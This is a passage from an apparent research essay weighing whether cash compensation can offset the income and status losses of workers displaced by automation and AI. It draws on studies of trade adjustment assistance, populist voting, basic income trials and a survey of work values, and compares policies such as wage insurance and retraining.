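In Gingrich's study, compensation through early retirement benefits, more public services and labour market regulation made little difference to exposed workers' votes. Where spending and regulation did matter, exposed workers were more likely to vote for the left and also for right-wing populists.

Right-wing populist voting could have risen even if every payment reduced the backlash, so the rise does not establish premise 4. Suppose that, without benefits, heavy job losses would push the populist vote to 20% in one country and light losses would push it to 10% in another. The first country spends more because it has more displaced workers, and its benefits bring the vote down to 16%. The second spends little, and its benefits bring the vote down to 9%. Benefits reduced the vote in both countries, but a comparison would link higher spending to more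 populism. Large welfare states also tend to have proportional electoral systems, which make it easier for new parties to win seats.

*Labour market policies and support for populist radical right parties* criticises Gingrich for treating everyone in automatable occupations as one group, and warns that benefits can backfire if they go to people potential radical-right voters dislike, such as immigrants. A worker with a routine job in a country with generous benefits may think none of the spending is for people like him.

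Most routine workers also keep their jobs, so they never receive an unemployment payment or an early pension. Kurer's results suggest that these workers are the ones drawn to the radical right. If so, benefits for workers who leave can at most reassure those who stay about the future.

Foster and Frieden, in *Compensation, Austerity, and Populism*, are more hopeful about compensation. They studied 189 elections in 17 Western European countries between 1990 and 2017 and found that populist parties did worse where governments spent more on income support for the unemployed. In their survey data, a 25% increase from average labour market spending went with a fall in the typical voter's probability of supporting a populist party from 13% to 7%. This fall is suspiciously large, because if the spending caused it, unemployment benefits would be one of the cheapest ways to defeat a populist party.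 Foster and Frieden avoid strong causal claims because spending depends on many other features of a country.

The results on spending cuts are more persuasive. A 20% cut in unemployment-adjusted spending was associated with a 6-percentage-point rise in the probability of supporting a populist party. The association was stronger among people who had been out of work for at least three months or found it very difficult to live on their income. An unrelated difference between countries, such as the electoral system, would be unlikely to affect mainly those people. Together with the austerity studies, these results are reasonable evidence that cuts increase the backlash. Raising spending might not reduce it by as much, because people may react more strongly to losing a benefit they relied on than to gaining one.

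### Trade adjustment assistance in the United States

The American scheme, trade adjustment assistance, provides better evidence because similar workers in the same country received very different treatment. Leibenluft (2026) traces its history in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*. President Kennedy proposed it alongside lower tariffs. Combined with unemployment insurance, it could pay up to 75% of a worker's former wage for a year, and for longer during training. But the government approved none of the 26 applications it received in the first six years. Congress relaxed the rules in 1974, and nearly 700,000 workers qualified in 1980. The Reagan administration turned down more than 85% of claims in 1981 and 1982. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022.

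*Punishing Presidents at the polls could be on the increase* (2011) describes how the political scientist Yotam Margalit matched every application for government training and income support between 1996 and 2004 with layoffs and votes in 3,111 counties. In 2004, President Bush lost roughly one vote for every seven jobs lost to foreign competition. According to the political science site Good Authority, this came to about 0.2 percentage points nationally, but more than 4 points in the hardest-hit counties. Bush lost less support where the government had approved a larger share of the affected workers for this aid.

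Studies of the 2016 election also suggest that compensation reduced the backlash. *Trump and trade* (Ritchie and You, 2021) found that support for Trump was lower where workers had received more trade assistance. This held in the Republican primary as well as the general election, so it does not just reflect a difference between Democratic and Republican areas. Leibenluft describes the effects as modest, however. *How responsive is Trade Adjustment Assistance* (Kim and Pelc, 2021) found that the areas where the programme responded least to import competition were more likely to shift towards Trump. *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection*, also by Kim and Pelc, reports fewer requests for protection against imports in counties with a history of successful applications for assistance.

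But politics may have influenced who got the money. *Policy and Politics* finds that approval depended partly on the president's party, how the state had voted and whether it was an election year. Margalit checked that higher refusal rates in Democratic counties did not explain his result, but other political connections could have helped a county get aid and also affected how it voted. Approval may also have had no effect, while refusal made workers angrier at the government for telling them that foreign competition was not to blame.

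Even if the programme did reduce the backlash, cash may not have been the reason, because the programme also paid for training. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained* (2022), by the economist Benjamin Hyman, compares workers whose applications were assigned more or less at random to government investigators with different approval rates. Workers with approved applications earned $50,000 more over ten years than they otherwise would have, although the yearly gain had disappeared by the end. Hyman attributes the lasting part of the gain to training rather than the payments. An earlier official evaluation estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant, but it covered only four years, around the time of the Great Recession.

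The programme later offered wage insurance to older workers who took a lower-paid job, covering part of the difference in pay. Hyman and two co-authors compared people just above and just below the qualifying age of 50 and found that the offer raised total earnings by $18,000 over four years. Recipients have both a job and extra money, so either the income-loss or the status-loss thesis could explain any decrease in their anger.

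Evidence about trade may not apply to automation. Margalit found that voters punished presidents much more for jobs lost to foreigners than for jobs lost to domestic competition, which he attributes to voters having someone obvious to blame. Chaudoin and Mangini point out that a better safety net would help manufacturing workers whether they lost their jobs to trade or automation, yet voters want different policies depending on the cause. A president who compensates workers displaced by machines may therefore win back fewer votes than one who compensates workers displaced by trade, because fewer people blamed the president for the job losses.

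### How compensation can fail without any loss of status

A worker who cares only about income will still be angry if compensation never arrives. Trade unions called the programme "burial insurance". Leibenluft compares the estimate that Chinese competition destroyed as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s with the programme's reach of about 130,000 workers a year between 2004 and 2006, fewer than 50,000 of whom entered training.

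The application process kept many workers out of the trade assistance programme. According to Kim and Pelc's *How Are Workers Compensated Following Trade Liberalization*, workers had to apply as a group, and most Americans had not heard of the programme. When members of Congress spoke or voted against it, fewer people in their districts applied, and more seemed to end up on disability benefits. An earlier study had estimated that each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker brought an area 23 cents per person in trade assistance and $8 in disability payments. Kim and Pelc think the trade assistance figure is too low by a factor of up to 3.3, which would still make it only about 76 cents. People on disability benefits rarely return to work, so many of them got some money but no route to another job.

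Slow decisions on applications for compensation also did political damage. The law required a decision within 40 days, but the average in 2009 was 153 days. Balcazar and Lee (2025), in *Bureaucratic Constraints on Supporting International Integration*, used the near-random assignment of cases to fast and slow investigators to estimate how delays affected votes. In the quarter of counties with the strongest unions, about 100 extra days of waiting raised the Republican share of the 2016 presidential vote by roughly 3 percentage points. The effect was similar whether the government approved or refused the applications.

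Three points is a lot for a programme that few people knew about. Balcazar and Lee attribute this to unions, whose members tell each other how their applications are going. Survey answers support this explanation, since delays made union members disapprove more of the president but had no such effect on other people. Waiting may have felt like an insult, but it also left families without money when they most needed it. A household that has used up its savings has reason to be angry even if it doesn't feel disrespected.

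Governments may also get no credit for the help they give. Kim and Gulotty (2024), in *Electoral Rewards and Punishments for Trade Compensation*, argue that voters take a compensation programme as a sign that trade is destroying jobs. They found that incumbents lost support because of compensation in places where imports had done little damage, presumably because people there had not been worried before. A government that announces payments for workers displaced by AI could frighten office staff who had thought their jobs were safe. Where damage is already obvious, people learn nothing new from the announcement. Expected aid can still help to pass a policy. *An Empirical Analysis of Trade-Related Redistribution and the Political Viability* (2014) found that members of Congress were more likely to vote for trade agreements when they expected more assistance.

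Benefit stigma is the shame of claiming public money, or the contempt that claimants expect from others. It involves status, but it comes from the benefit programme rather than from automation. A worker who lost only pay to automation could still refuse a benefit because claiming it would be humiliating. If enough workers refuse, the payments will do little to prevent a backlash over income.

The design of a benefit seems to affect how much stigma it carries. In the 1970s, a trial called Mincome guaranteed a minimum income to residents of the Canadian town of Dauphin. *More Normal than Welfare* (Calnitsky 2016) examines what participants said about it at the time. Many who looked down on welfare were willing to take Mincome, which was open to people in and out of work and involved fewer intrusive questions. The money came from the state in both cases, so premise 4 is too broad if it means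 that public payments always lower a person's standing. But sparing people further shame does less for them than restoring the respect that came with a job.

### What threatened workers ask for

Workers at risk of automation want only slightly more redistribution than other workers do. In *Automation and the Welfare State*, Thewissen and Rueda (2019) analysed the answers of 64,639 people on whether governments should reduce income differences. A one-standard-deviation increase in the routine content of a person's job raised support by about 0.05 on a five-point scale. By comparison, someone with half the average income scored about 0.2 higher than someone with one and a half times the average.

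Thewissen and Rueda see redistribution as insurance that people in routine jobs want in case they later lose their income. When they held the unemployment rate of each person's broad occupational group constant, the association between routine work and support for redistribution fell by over 40%, as expected if people are partly responding to the risk of losing their jobs. Routine work did not predict trust in the police or the courts, so these workers were not just more discontented in general. This is evidence that threatened workers value money, but the effect is small, so other concerns could matter a lot too.

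Telling people that automation threatens jobs does not reliably make them want more help. The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three experiments that informed people about possible job losses from automation. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019), the information neither reduced opposition to globalisation nor increased support for policies to prepare workers. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) adds that people kept their views on immigration and trade even after seeing evidence that automation was the greater risk to jobs. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a later study in which Zhang and Anil Menon gave people forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive, some as early as 2026. Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious but did not meaningfully change their support for measures such as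 retraining.

Displaced workers may still accept compensation despite these null results. Reading a forecast differs from watching colleagues leave, and people who doubt that the government can help may see no point in asking. Support for social policy also does not always depend on fear. In an experiment reported in *Rage Against the Machine* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024), British adults who used generative AI felt no more at risk than the control group and liked the technology better, yet they became more supportive of progressive social policy. People may also already want intervention without special prompting. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) found substantial demand for it among 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy.

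Im (2021) found in *Status Decline and Welfare Competition Worries from an Automating World of Work* that Western Europeans in routine jobs tended to favour making unemployed people accept worse-paid or unsuitable work. This seems contrary to their interests, since they are more likely than most to need unemployment benefit one day. Im suggests that they want to distance themselves from the unemployed. A worker whose own standing is slipping can still feel superior to someone on benefits by stressing that he earns his living.

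If this is right, it is some of the best support for premise 4. Someone who has spent years looking down on claimants will feel that receiving benefits lowers their own status, however generous the payments are. But Im also suggests that routine workers may see the unemployed as competitors for a limited pot of money that they may need themselves. Strict rules would then protect these workers' future income. The surveys did not measure which motive people had.

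The effect of hardship is also inconclusive. IFOW reports that the link between automation risk and support for work requirements was stronger where people were struggling financially and weakened where hardship eased. Competition for benefits easily explains this. Im and Komp-Leukkunen instead argue that hardship makes the threat to status real. That is possible, but it also implies that relieving hardship would reduce some of the anxiety about status.

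These workers do not necessarily want lower benefits either. Foster and Frieden cite surveys in which populist voters were the most in favour of higher spending on traditional cash benefits, and the least in favour of new spending on education, childcare and workfare (benefits tied to work). Their dislike of workfare fits poorly with Im's finding, though populist voters and routine workers are different groups. People may well want generous payments for those they think have earned them and strict conditions for everyone else.

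### Cash compared with work

A more direct way to test premise 4 is to give some people money and others a job that pays the same. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports such an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh. One group received weekly cash, another received paid work of equal value, and a control group received neither. Work improved psychological well-being substantially more than cash did, and 66% of those with jobs were willing to keep working temporarily without pay.

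In Jacobs's terms, these refugees got more of the non-monetary goods of work from a job than they could find elsewhere, so replacing the wage did not fully replace the job. The experiment is strong evidence for that claim but not for the importance of esteem. The refugees had few chances to work and little else to fill their days, so a job may have helped mainly by giving them something to do. A European clerk with a family, a garden and a football club might miss work less. The researchers also measured only well-being, not political anger.

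Studies of unemployment in richer countries consistently find that income is only part of the loss. *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (Winkelmann and Winkelmann, 1998) followed German men over time and found that losing a job reduced their life satisfaction far more than the lost income could explain. The extra unhappiness could come from boredom, loneliness or worry about future income as well as from shame.

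*Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb 2014) isolates something close to standing by looking at Germans who went straight from long-term unemployment into retirement. Retirement gave these people no colleagues, tasks or daily routine, yet they became much more satisfied with their lives. The paper argues that society expects people of working age, but not pensioners, to have a job, so retiring meant they no longer fell short of the norm. Some of the gain may have come from the security of a pension, or from no longer having to apply for jobs. Still, the study suggests that the respect that comes with a payment can depend on what people take the payment to mean. It also makes Gingrich's result harder to explain by shame alone, since early retirement was one of the forms of compensation she examined.

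Guaranteed-income trials can show whether money changes political attitudes. The largest recent American trial gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* (Broockman, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that the money had little effect on recipients' political views or participation. This fits the prediction that cash will not end a backlash. But the researchers chose recipients because they had low incomes, not because they had lost work to automation, so many had no particular loss for the money to compensate for.

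Finland's trial changed the conditions of a payment more than its size. In 2017 and 2018 the government gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month, about the same as the basic unemployment benefit, without requiring them to look for work. In a survey near the end, recipients were more satisfied with their lives than a control group and had more trust in other people and public institutions. Being trusted with the money may have made them feel more respected. However, fewer than a third of the recipients answered the survey. Recipients could also keep the payment if they found a job, so some of them had more money as well.

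## What workers expect to lose to AI

Many of the workers whom governments compensated in the past came from factories, but AI can also do a good deal of professional and creative work. According to the Kiel Institute's *Who is Afraid of AI?* (2026), the most exposed occupations demand a lot of thinking but little physical effort or contact with people. They include data analysts, software developers and translators, while construction labourers and nursing aides are among the least exposed. Brookings, an American think tank, also finds much of the exposure among well-paid office workers in big cities.

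People in these occupations tend to have more status to lose than routine workers, and they are better placed to protest its loss. A screenwriter or a lawyer can protest through a professional association or a newspaper, whereas the workers most exposed to earlier automation were less likely than others to vote. But professionals also have more pay to lose, so a fierce reaction from them would fit both the status-loss and income-loss theses. Researchers would need to find out which loss professionals mind to tell the two explanations apart.

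### Fear of job loss and actual job losses

For *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 25,100 Americans between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, workers put the chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%. A 2024 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put workers' expected risk of losing their job for any reason within one year at 13%, which would come to about 24% over two years. But in the 2026 paper, more than half of workers who did not use AI at work, and 40% of those who did, put the risk from AI below 5%, so the average depends heavily on a smaller number of workers who gave much higher estimates.

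Job losses so far have been smaller than these fears suggest. Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of generative AI on job postings or layoffs in the more exposed occupations, though other studies they cite found losses among young and entry-level workers. Their results, published in July 2026, also cannot show how later, more capable systems will affect employment, so workers who expect to lose their jobs within two years may be right even if nobody in their occupation has lost one yet.

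Workers who used AI more were more afraid of it. Each additional ten hours of use a week was associated with a 3.2 percentage point increase in perceived risk, even among people in the same broad occupation. Nearly half of the less worried users used AI for writing, compared with about a third of the more worried. The more worried users more often used it for programming, mathematics or designing technology. Hartley and colleagues suggest that people become afraid when they watch AI do a core part of their job. Some may instead use AI heavily because they are already afraid of falling behind.

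The survey asked only about losing a job, which is a question about economic insecurity. A programmer who expected to keep their job but be less admired could have answered 0%.

Complaints about AI at work go beyond job loss. *Why office workers are turning against AI* (Merchant, 2026) reports on an analysis by Glassdoor, where employees review their employers. Among reviews that mentioned AI, the positive share fell from 81% in 2019 to 43% in 2026, when 53% were negative. The most common complaint was fear of replacement, at 20%. Another 14% of complaints were about having to use AI tools, and 10% were about surveillance or the use of AI to communicate with staff. Directors and executives were the most positive, while 98% of reviews by insurance claims adjusters were negative. Merchant concludes that people's feelings about AI depend on how much power they have at work. In a newspaper column,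 *AI Is the greatest grievance machine ever*, Wooldridge (2026) regards the loss of agency as the largest problem.

These complaints show what some people mind, but the percentages do not describe workers in general because reviewers are self-selected. An accountant whose manager dictates which software to use has lost some control over the job. This is not a loss of pay or, in itself, of other people's esteem, so such complaints support the status-loss thesis only if workers take the order as a sign of contempt.

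### Four reasons for working

Jacobs measured directly what people value in their jobs. In June and July 2026, the polling organisation More in Common surveyed 8,234 working-age adults for the study in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Workers rated how important various aspects of work were to them, and Jacobs used the highest-rated aspect to sort 6,224 of them into four "work values profiles":

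- Intrinsic workers (33%) care most about purpose, learning and contributing to society.
- Transactional workers (26%) care most about pay and benefits.
- Community workers (23%) care most about belonging and meeting people.
- Status-driven workers (17%) care most about "social status or recognition from others".

Professionals and managers do not seem to care more about status than manual workers do, though they may have more of it to lose. The share of workers who were status-driven was about the same in white-collar and manual jobs, and it was 19% in both the richest and the poorest third of households. The share varied much more between countries, from 10% in Britain to 27% in India. Pay mattered most in the United States, where 38% of workers were transactional, compared with 19% in Denmark.

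The survey then asked what guaranteed income would persuade people to quit their jobs. The offers began at 60% of their current salary and rose in steps of 10 percentage points to 120%, with benefits such as healthcare and pensions unchanged. A slight majority would leave for 80% of their salary or less. About 75% would leave for their full salary or less, but 20% refused even 120%.

Jacobs doubts that expected pay rises explain many of the refusals, though some workers may have refused because a payment based on their present salary would not cover future rises. Workers under 30, who have the most pay rises ahead of them, asked for less than older workers did. High earners were no more likely than low earners to refuse every offer.

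### The price of leaving a $60,000 job

In its full form, Jacobs's compensation formula splits the non-monetary premium, the amount a worker needs on top of pay, into three parts:

T* = M + (β<sub>I</sub>/α)(I<sub>W</sub> − I<sub>NW</sub>) + (β<sub>C</sub>/α)(C<sub>W</sub> − C<sub>NW</sub>) + (β<sub>S</sub>/α)(S<sub>W</sub> − S<sub>NW</sub>)

As before, T* is full compensation, M is pay and α is the value of an extra unit of income. I, C and S stand for purpose, community and status, either in the job (W) or outside it (NW), and each β is how much the worker cares about the corresponding good.

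Suppose a worker earns $60,000 a year and would need another $3,000 to make up for lost purpose, $1,000 for lost companionship and $2,000 for lost status. Full compensation would then be $66,000. If the worker would have higher status outside the job, the amount for status might be −$2,000, and $62,000 would be enough.

The survey answers give a rough estimate of T*, and subtracting the salary from it gives the premium. The table shows the results for the median worker in each profile, including workers who refused every offer when finding the median.

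| Profile | Refused 120% of salary | Median payment needed | On a $60,000 salary | Implied premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 23% | 90% | $54,000 | −$6,000 |
| Community | 17% | 80% | $48,000 | −$12,000 |
| Transactional | 14% | 80% | $48,000 | −$12,000 |
| Status-driven | 17% | 70% | $42,000 | −$18,000 |

The median worker in every profile would accept less than their salary, so the implied premium is negative. Their jobs may still give them purpose and company. The formula has no separate term for free time, and many people would give up some income to avoid the commute and the early start. But people on a salary of $60,000 who refused every offer turned down $72,000, so their premium must be more than $12,000.

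Jacobs calculates a different premium, which is how much more intrinsic workers want than transactional workers do. After adjusting for income, occupation, country and other characteristics, this premium is 1.85% of salary among people who accepted one of the offers, or $1,110 a year on a $60,000 salary. It rises to 5.77%, or $3,462, in a model that also includes people who refused. Both amounts are small relative to salary, but they measure only the difference between the two groups, not the full value either group places on its work.

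About a quarter of workers would not leave their jobs even if they were still paid their full salary, which suggests that replacing wages would not fully compensate everyone. However, these results are evidence against the stronger claim that cash would not compensate most people.

Workers who thought AI was likely to replace them would accept a smaller payment to leave their jobs. For each standard deviation of perceived threat, the payment they wanted fell by 4.0% of salary among community workers, 3.4% among intrinsic workers, 2.6% among status-driven workers and 2.1% among transactional workers. Economic insecurity could explain the fall, since a guaranteed $50,000 may be worth more than a $60,000 salary that could stop next year, but it does not explain why the fall was largest among community and intrinsic workers, who value company and purpose. They may expect AI to take over the enjoyable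 parts of their jobs before it replaces them. Pessimistic people may also be more likely both to expect the worst from AI and to settle for less.

### Why status-driven workers would leave for less

Status-driven workers asked for less compensation than transactional workers, who work for the money, although Jacobs had expected them to ask for more. The gap was 2.2% of salary among workers who accepted an offer. When Jacobs included those who refused every offer, it shrank to 1.3% and could easily have been due to chance. The safest reading is that status-driven workers want about as much as transactional workers and clearly less than intrinsic workers. This counts against the idea that money cannot make up for lost status, because the workers who care most about status should then have been the hardest to compensate.

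Jacobs suggests that status-driven workers see a guaranteed income as a way to pay for a move to more prestigious work. If they lost their job and received a basic income, 55% said they would look for paid work or start a business, compared with 39% of transactional workers. But after adjustment for age, income and other differences, intrinsic and community workers were almost as likely to give this answer. Status-driven workers were also the most confident of finding another good job, which may explain more of the difference than a wish for prestige does.

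Alternatively, the profile may measure how much people want status rather than how much they have. In the formula, these workers have a high β<sub>S</sub> but may have a low S<sub>W</sub>. A junior accountant who longs for recognition but never gets any would lose little status by leaving.

The question also described a voluntary exit. Someone who chooses to leave with a guaranteed income may look lucky to the neighbours, while someone whose employer replaces them with software may look useless, even if both receive the same amount. As Jacobs describes it, the question also did not rule out taking another job while keeping the payment. Many of these workers may not have felt that they were losing status, so the result does not refute the premise that money cannot restore it. But the survey gives more support to loss of purpose than to loss of status as the main reason cash would fail.

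There are other reasons for caution:

- One survey item measured status, while two or three items measured each of the other values. About a third of the workers with a profile had tied scores, and Jacobs assigned them to the value for which such a high score was rarer.
- At least half of the status-driven workers who accepted an offer took the first one, at 60% of salary. They might have taken less.
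- About 70% of status-driven workers lived in Denmark or India, and the Indian respondents were mostly urban graduates who answered online. Jacobs adjusted for country, but the British and American results rest on only 331 status-driven people.
- Nobody had to give up a real job.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, supported the data collection, and Jacobs works there as well as at Oxford. The company has an interest in how governments respond to job losses from AI, which is a reason to want an independent repeat of the survey, though the study does report results that contradict its hypotheses.

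### AI threat and populist voting

The status-loss thesis predicts that people who value their job for its status will turn to populists when AI threatens that job. Jacobs found no significant link in any of the four profiles between expecting AI to replace one's own job and intending to vote for a right-wing or populist party.

Jacobs also measured threat by asking whether AI would harm the number and quality of jobs in the respondent's industry, and found the opposite pattern. For each standard deviation increase in expected harm, the odds of supporting a right-wing or populist party were about 18% lower among intrinsic workers and 13% lower among status-driven workers. The other two profiles showed no clear link.

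This is the most direct test so far of whether concern for status links AI to populism, but it is a weak one. People from richer households were more likely to support the parties in Jacobs's category, which suggests the category includes many ordinary conservatives. If a manager who felt threatened by AI switched from a conservative party to the radical right, the measure would not change. The survey also cannot show whether expectations about AI changed anyone's vote or whether left-wing voters were already gloomier about AI.

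People who expected AI to replace their job may not have felt threatened. Among status-driven workers who expected to be replaced, 54% thought AI would be good for the amount of work in their industry, compared with 23% of transactional workers. Perhaps the status-driven workers expected to move into something better. If they thought AI would do the dull work and free them for a promotion, they had no reason to join a backlash.

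In Britain, where the survey included more political questions, white-collar workers who expected AI to replace them held more left-wing views on redistribution and corporate power. The association was modest, with views about 0.14 standard deviations further left for each standard deviation increase in perceived threat. Manual and service workers showed no clear pattern. The income-loss thesis easily explains the white-collar result, since people who may lose a good salary have more reason to want insurance. Standard theories of political economy predicted the same reaction from routine workers.

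### Whether exposed professionals turn left or right

Other studies find workers exposed to AI moving in different political directions, partly because they do not always expect to lose from it. Lall (2026), in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, found that Western Europeans in more exposed occupations were less supportive of redistribution, the left and the populist right, and more supportive of the mainstream right. Lall argues that this is because many of them expect AI to make them more productive and better paid. They resemble the British graduates who gained from earlier digital technology and became more content with the status quo.

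*How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* reaches the opposite conclusion about the radical right, finding more support for it in occupations exposed to AI across 26 European countries. It measures exposure by comparing the tasks in each occupation with the capabilities described in AI patents. But its survey data come from rounds of the European Social Survey that began in 2016, and most of the answers predate ChatGPT, so few of those workers can have been reacting to generative AI. The association may reflect earlier kinds of automation or other features of the same occupations.

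Asking people whether they expect to win or lose avoids some of this confusion. In the British study *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations*, 24% of workers expected to lose from AI and 10% expected to gain. The two groups had similar levels of support for redistribution but differed on immigration and on spending for education and training. This fits poorly with a simple version of the income-loss thesis, in which people who expect to lose should want more redistribution. It is also in some tension with Jacobs's British results, though that scale also covers corporate power, and someone can want to limit the power of large companies without wanting higher benefits.

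The experiment by Haslberger and colleagues provides better evidence of cause and effect. In July 2023 they asked 1,041 British adults with ChatGPT accounts to improve an email, judge two arguments and answer questions about a difficult text, with or without ChatGPT. Those who used it placed themselves further to the left and favoured more progressive social policy, especially state-funded training. Haslberger and colleagues attribute this to concern for other people who might lose their jobs, since the users felt no more at risk themselves than those who worked without it. If they are right, some political reaction to AI will come from people who have lost neither income nor standing and do not expect to.

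The shift to the left may be smaller than it seems, because respondents gave their political position just after answering questions about social policy and may have wanted their answers to be consistent. A half-hour survey also gives people only limited exposure to AI. The University of St.Gallen, where Haslberger works, notes that people may feel more at risk as companies use AI more widely.

These studies give little reason to expect AI-exposed professionals to follow routine workers to the radical right. Those who expect to gain lean towards the mainstream right. Those who feel threatened may lean left on economic policy, but the evidence for this is mostly British and not entirely consistent. None of the studies follows professionals who have lost their jobs to AI, and their politics could be quite different.

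### Demand for regulation

Threatened workers may care less about compensation than about slowing the technology down. Haslberger and colleagues describe a Spanish experiment in which information about the risks of new technology increased support for slowing technological change but not for compensation. In their own experiment, using ChatGPT made British participants less likely to want government limits on AI. The results are compatible, since the Spanish participants read about a danger while the British participants used a helpful tool. As more people use AI at work, demand for regulation may depend on which experience is more common.

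People who want AI regulated may not campaign for it. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, gave people in the United States, Germany and Italy competing political messages about the economic effects of AI. The messages shifted their policy preferences in the intended direction but made them less willing to take political action, such as signing online petitions. A politician who attacks AI might therefore persuade people without gaining many activists.

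Support among politicians for restricting AI is also limited. In the 33 parliaments that Chueri and Törnberg studied, 22% of proposals on AI and work were for regulation or restriction, while 55% were for investment and faster adoption. About nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear view of AI's effect on work described AI as a threat. Speeches by the mainstream and radical right mostly described it as an opportunity. This may help explain why Jacobs found no link between AI threat and populist voting, because the radical right rarely offers protection to workers who want it. If radical-right parties changed their position, the voting pattern might change too.

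There are signs of such a change in the United States. Wooldridge observes that Bernie Sanders, on the left, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley often sound interchangeable on the need to regulate AI. But they are only two senators, and the American speeches in Chueri and Törnberg's data, which end in April 2026, strongly emphasized opportunity.

When politicians did describe AI as a threat, they talked mainly about money. Job displacement and insecure incomes made up 53% of this material and control over workers 20%, while the rest concerned skills gaps and falling behind in the AI economy. Lost respect was not among the main topics. This is only indirect evidence of what workers think, and a speech about job losses may appeal to people's hurt pride without mentioning it. Still, if voters most wanted to hear about lost status, some politicians would probably have talked about it more.

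Creative workers seem to have drawn attention to their concerns. Copyright and the protection of creative work and the media accounted for 36% of the material on regulation, compared with 13% for platform work, human oversight and the use of algorithms to manage staff. Media companies also lobby on copyright, so not all of this attention is due to artists and writers. Their demands also do not show whether they care more about losing income or status, because copyright can give an author both a fee and a say in what happens to the work.

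## Compensation policies that address standing as well as income

Workers who lose their jobs to AI may lose income, security, standing, and the purpose and companionship that work provides. A permanent payment can replace the income and security, but governments would need other policies to replace the rest. The table rates nine policies by what each could replace if it worked as intended. The ratings for standing are the least certain, because few studies have measured it.

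| Policy | Income | Security | Standing | Purpose and company | How it could lower standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed income | Partly, depending on the amount | Yes, if permanent | Little | Indirectly, by freeing time | Others may look down on recipients without jobs |
| Shares in AI profits | Little at first | Partly | Little | No | A small payment may look like a token |
| Wage insurance | Partly, for a limited time | Little | Partly, through a new job | Partly, through a new job | It encourages people to accept lower-ranked work |
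| Retraining | Only if it leads to a good job | Only if the new job lasts | Partly, through a new occupation | Partly | It can imply that a worker's old skills are worthless |
| Job guarantee | Up to the programme's wage | Yes | Partly, if others respect the work | Yes | Officials may invent pointless tasks |
| Payment for care or civic work | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Low pay can mark the work as unimportant |
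| A say over adoption | Only if it saves jobs or pay | Partly | Yes, within the firm | Partly | Managers may consult workers and ignore them |
| Regional investment | For people who get the new jobs | Partly | Partly, for the whole area | Partly | Officials may label a town a failure |
| Slower adoption | Yes, for a while | Partly | Yes, for a while | Yes, for a while | Everyone may know that a machine could do the job |

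### Guaranteed income and shares in AI profits

A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, with no means test or work requirement. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner argue in *Welfare for the 21st century* (Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, 2026) that it avoids stigma because receiving it does not suggest that a person has failed. But people who feel no shame in claiming the payment may still be ashamed of having no job. In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), a Google DeepMind review of research on people without paid work, Chan, Bales and colleagues expect the belief that everyone ought to work to persist for some time, especially if AI displaces only some workers.

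Kasy and Lehner describe a randomised trial in Germany that paid people €1,200 a month for three years. Recipients' mental health, life satisfaction and sense of purpose improved a great deal, and part of the improvement lasted after the payments ended. This suggests that cash can provide purpose, but the result may not apply to displaced workers. The payments had almost no effect on employment, so recipients who had jobs mostly kept the benefits of working, while a displaced worker would get only the money.

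Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, calculated that paying every American $1,000 a month would use up almost all federal revenue. The payments would replace only a fifth of a $60,000 salary.

AI companies have proposed giving people a share of the profits from AI, either instead of a fixed payment or alongside one. In June, Anthropic (2026) published an economic policy framework that would give Americans investment accounts funded partly with shares in AI companies. Holders could spend the money on retraining or moving house. Anthropic concedes that the accounts would grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon. OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund, according to Fortune (2026).

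People may find a dividend easier to accept than welfare, because they receive it as owners. But if everyone gets the same dividend, it does nothing in particular for translators whose occupation has lost prestige. The nearest precedent is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays the state's residents from its oil wealth. Kasy and Lehner cite research that found little harm to employment there, but that finding doesn't show whether the dividend affects recipients' standing.

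### Wage insurance and retraining

The American trade assistance programme offered older workers wage insurance that covered up to half the gap between their old and new pay, for up to two years. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, found that eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, but that this effect disappeared after four years. They estimate that the scheme paid for itself, because the government spent less on unemployment benefits and collected more tax. A much larger scheme might not, since subsidised workers could take jobs that other people would have filled.

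Trials elsewhere were less successful. A Canadian scheme had only modest effects, partly because workers had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. Few people used a German scheme, which required them to apply before starting a new job. Anthropic acknowledges these results but still recommends wage insurance now, before AI has caused high unemployment.

The top-up need not embarrass workers, because their colleagues don't have to know about it. But it makes lower-paid jobs more attractive, and an analyst who becomes a receptionist may feel the drop in rank every day. Hyman and colleagues found no sign that eligible workers ended up in worse jobs, but they judged job quality by the employer's age and size and by earnings growth, which don't measure how much other people respect the job.

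Retraining is meant to give people a new occupation as well as a wage. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, traditional government courses have a mixed record, while short courses linked to particular employers have raised incomes significantly. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) used data from Virginia and concluded that wage insurance and training may have similar long-run effects on jobs and earnings. Retraining may also lower workers' standing by turning experienced workers into beginners, perhaps more than once if AI takes over the new occupation too.

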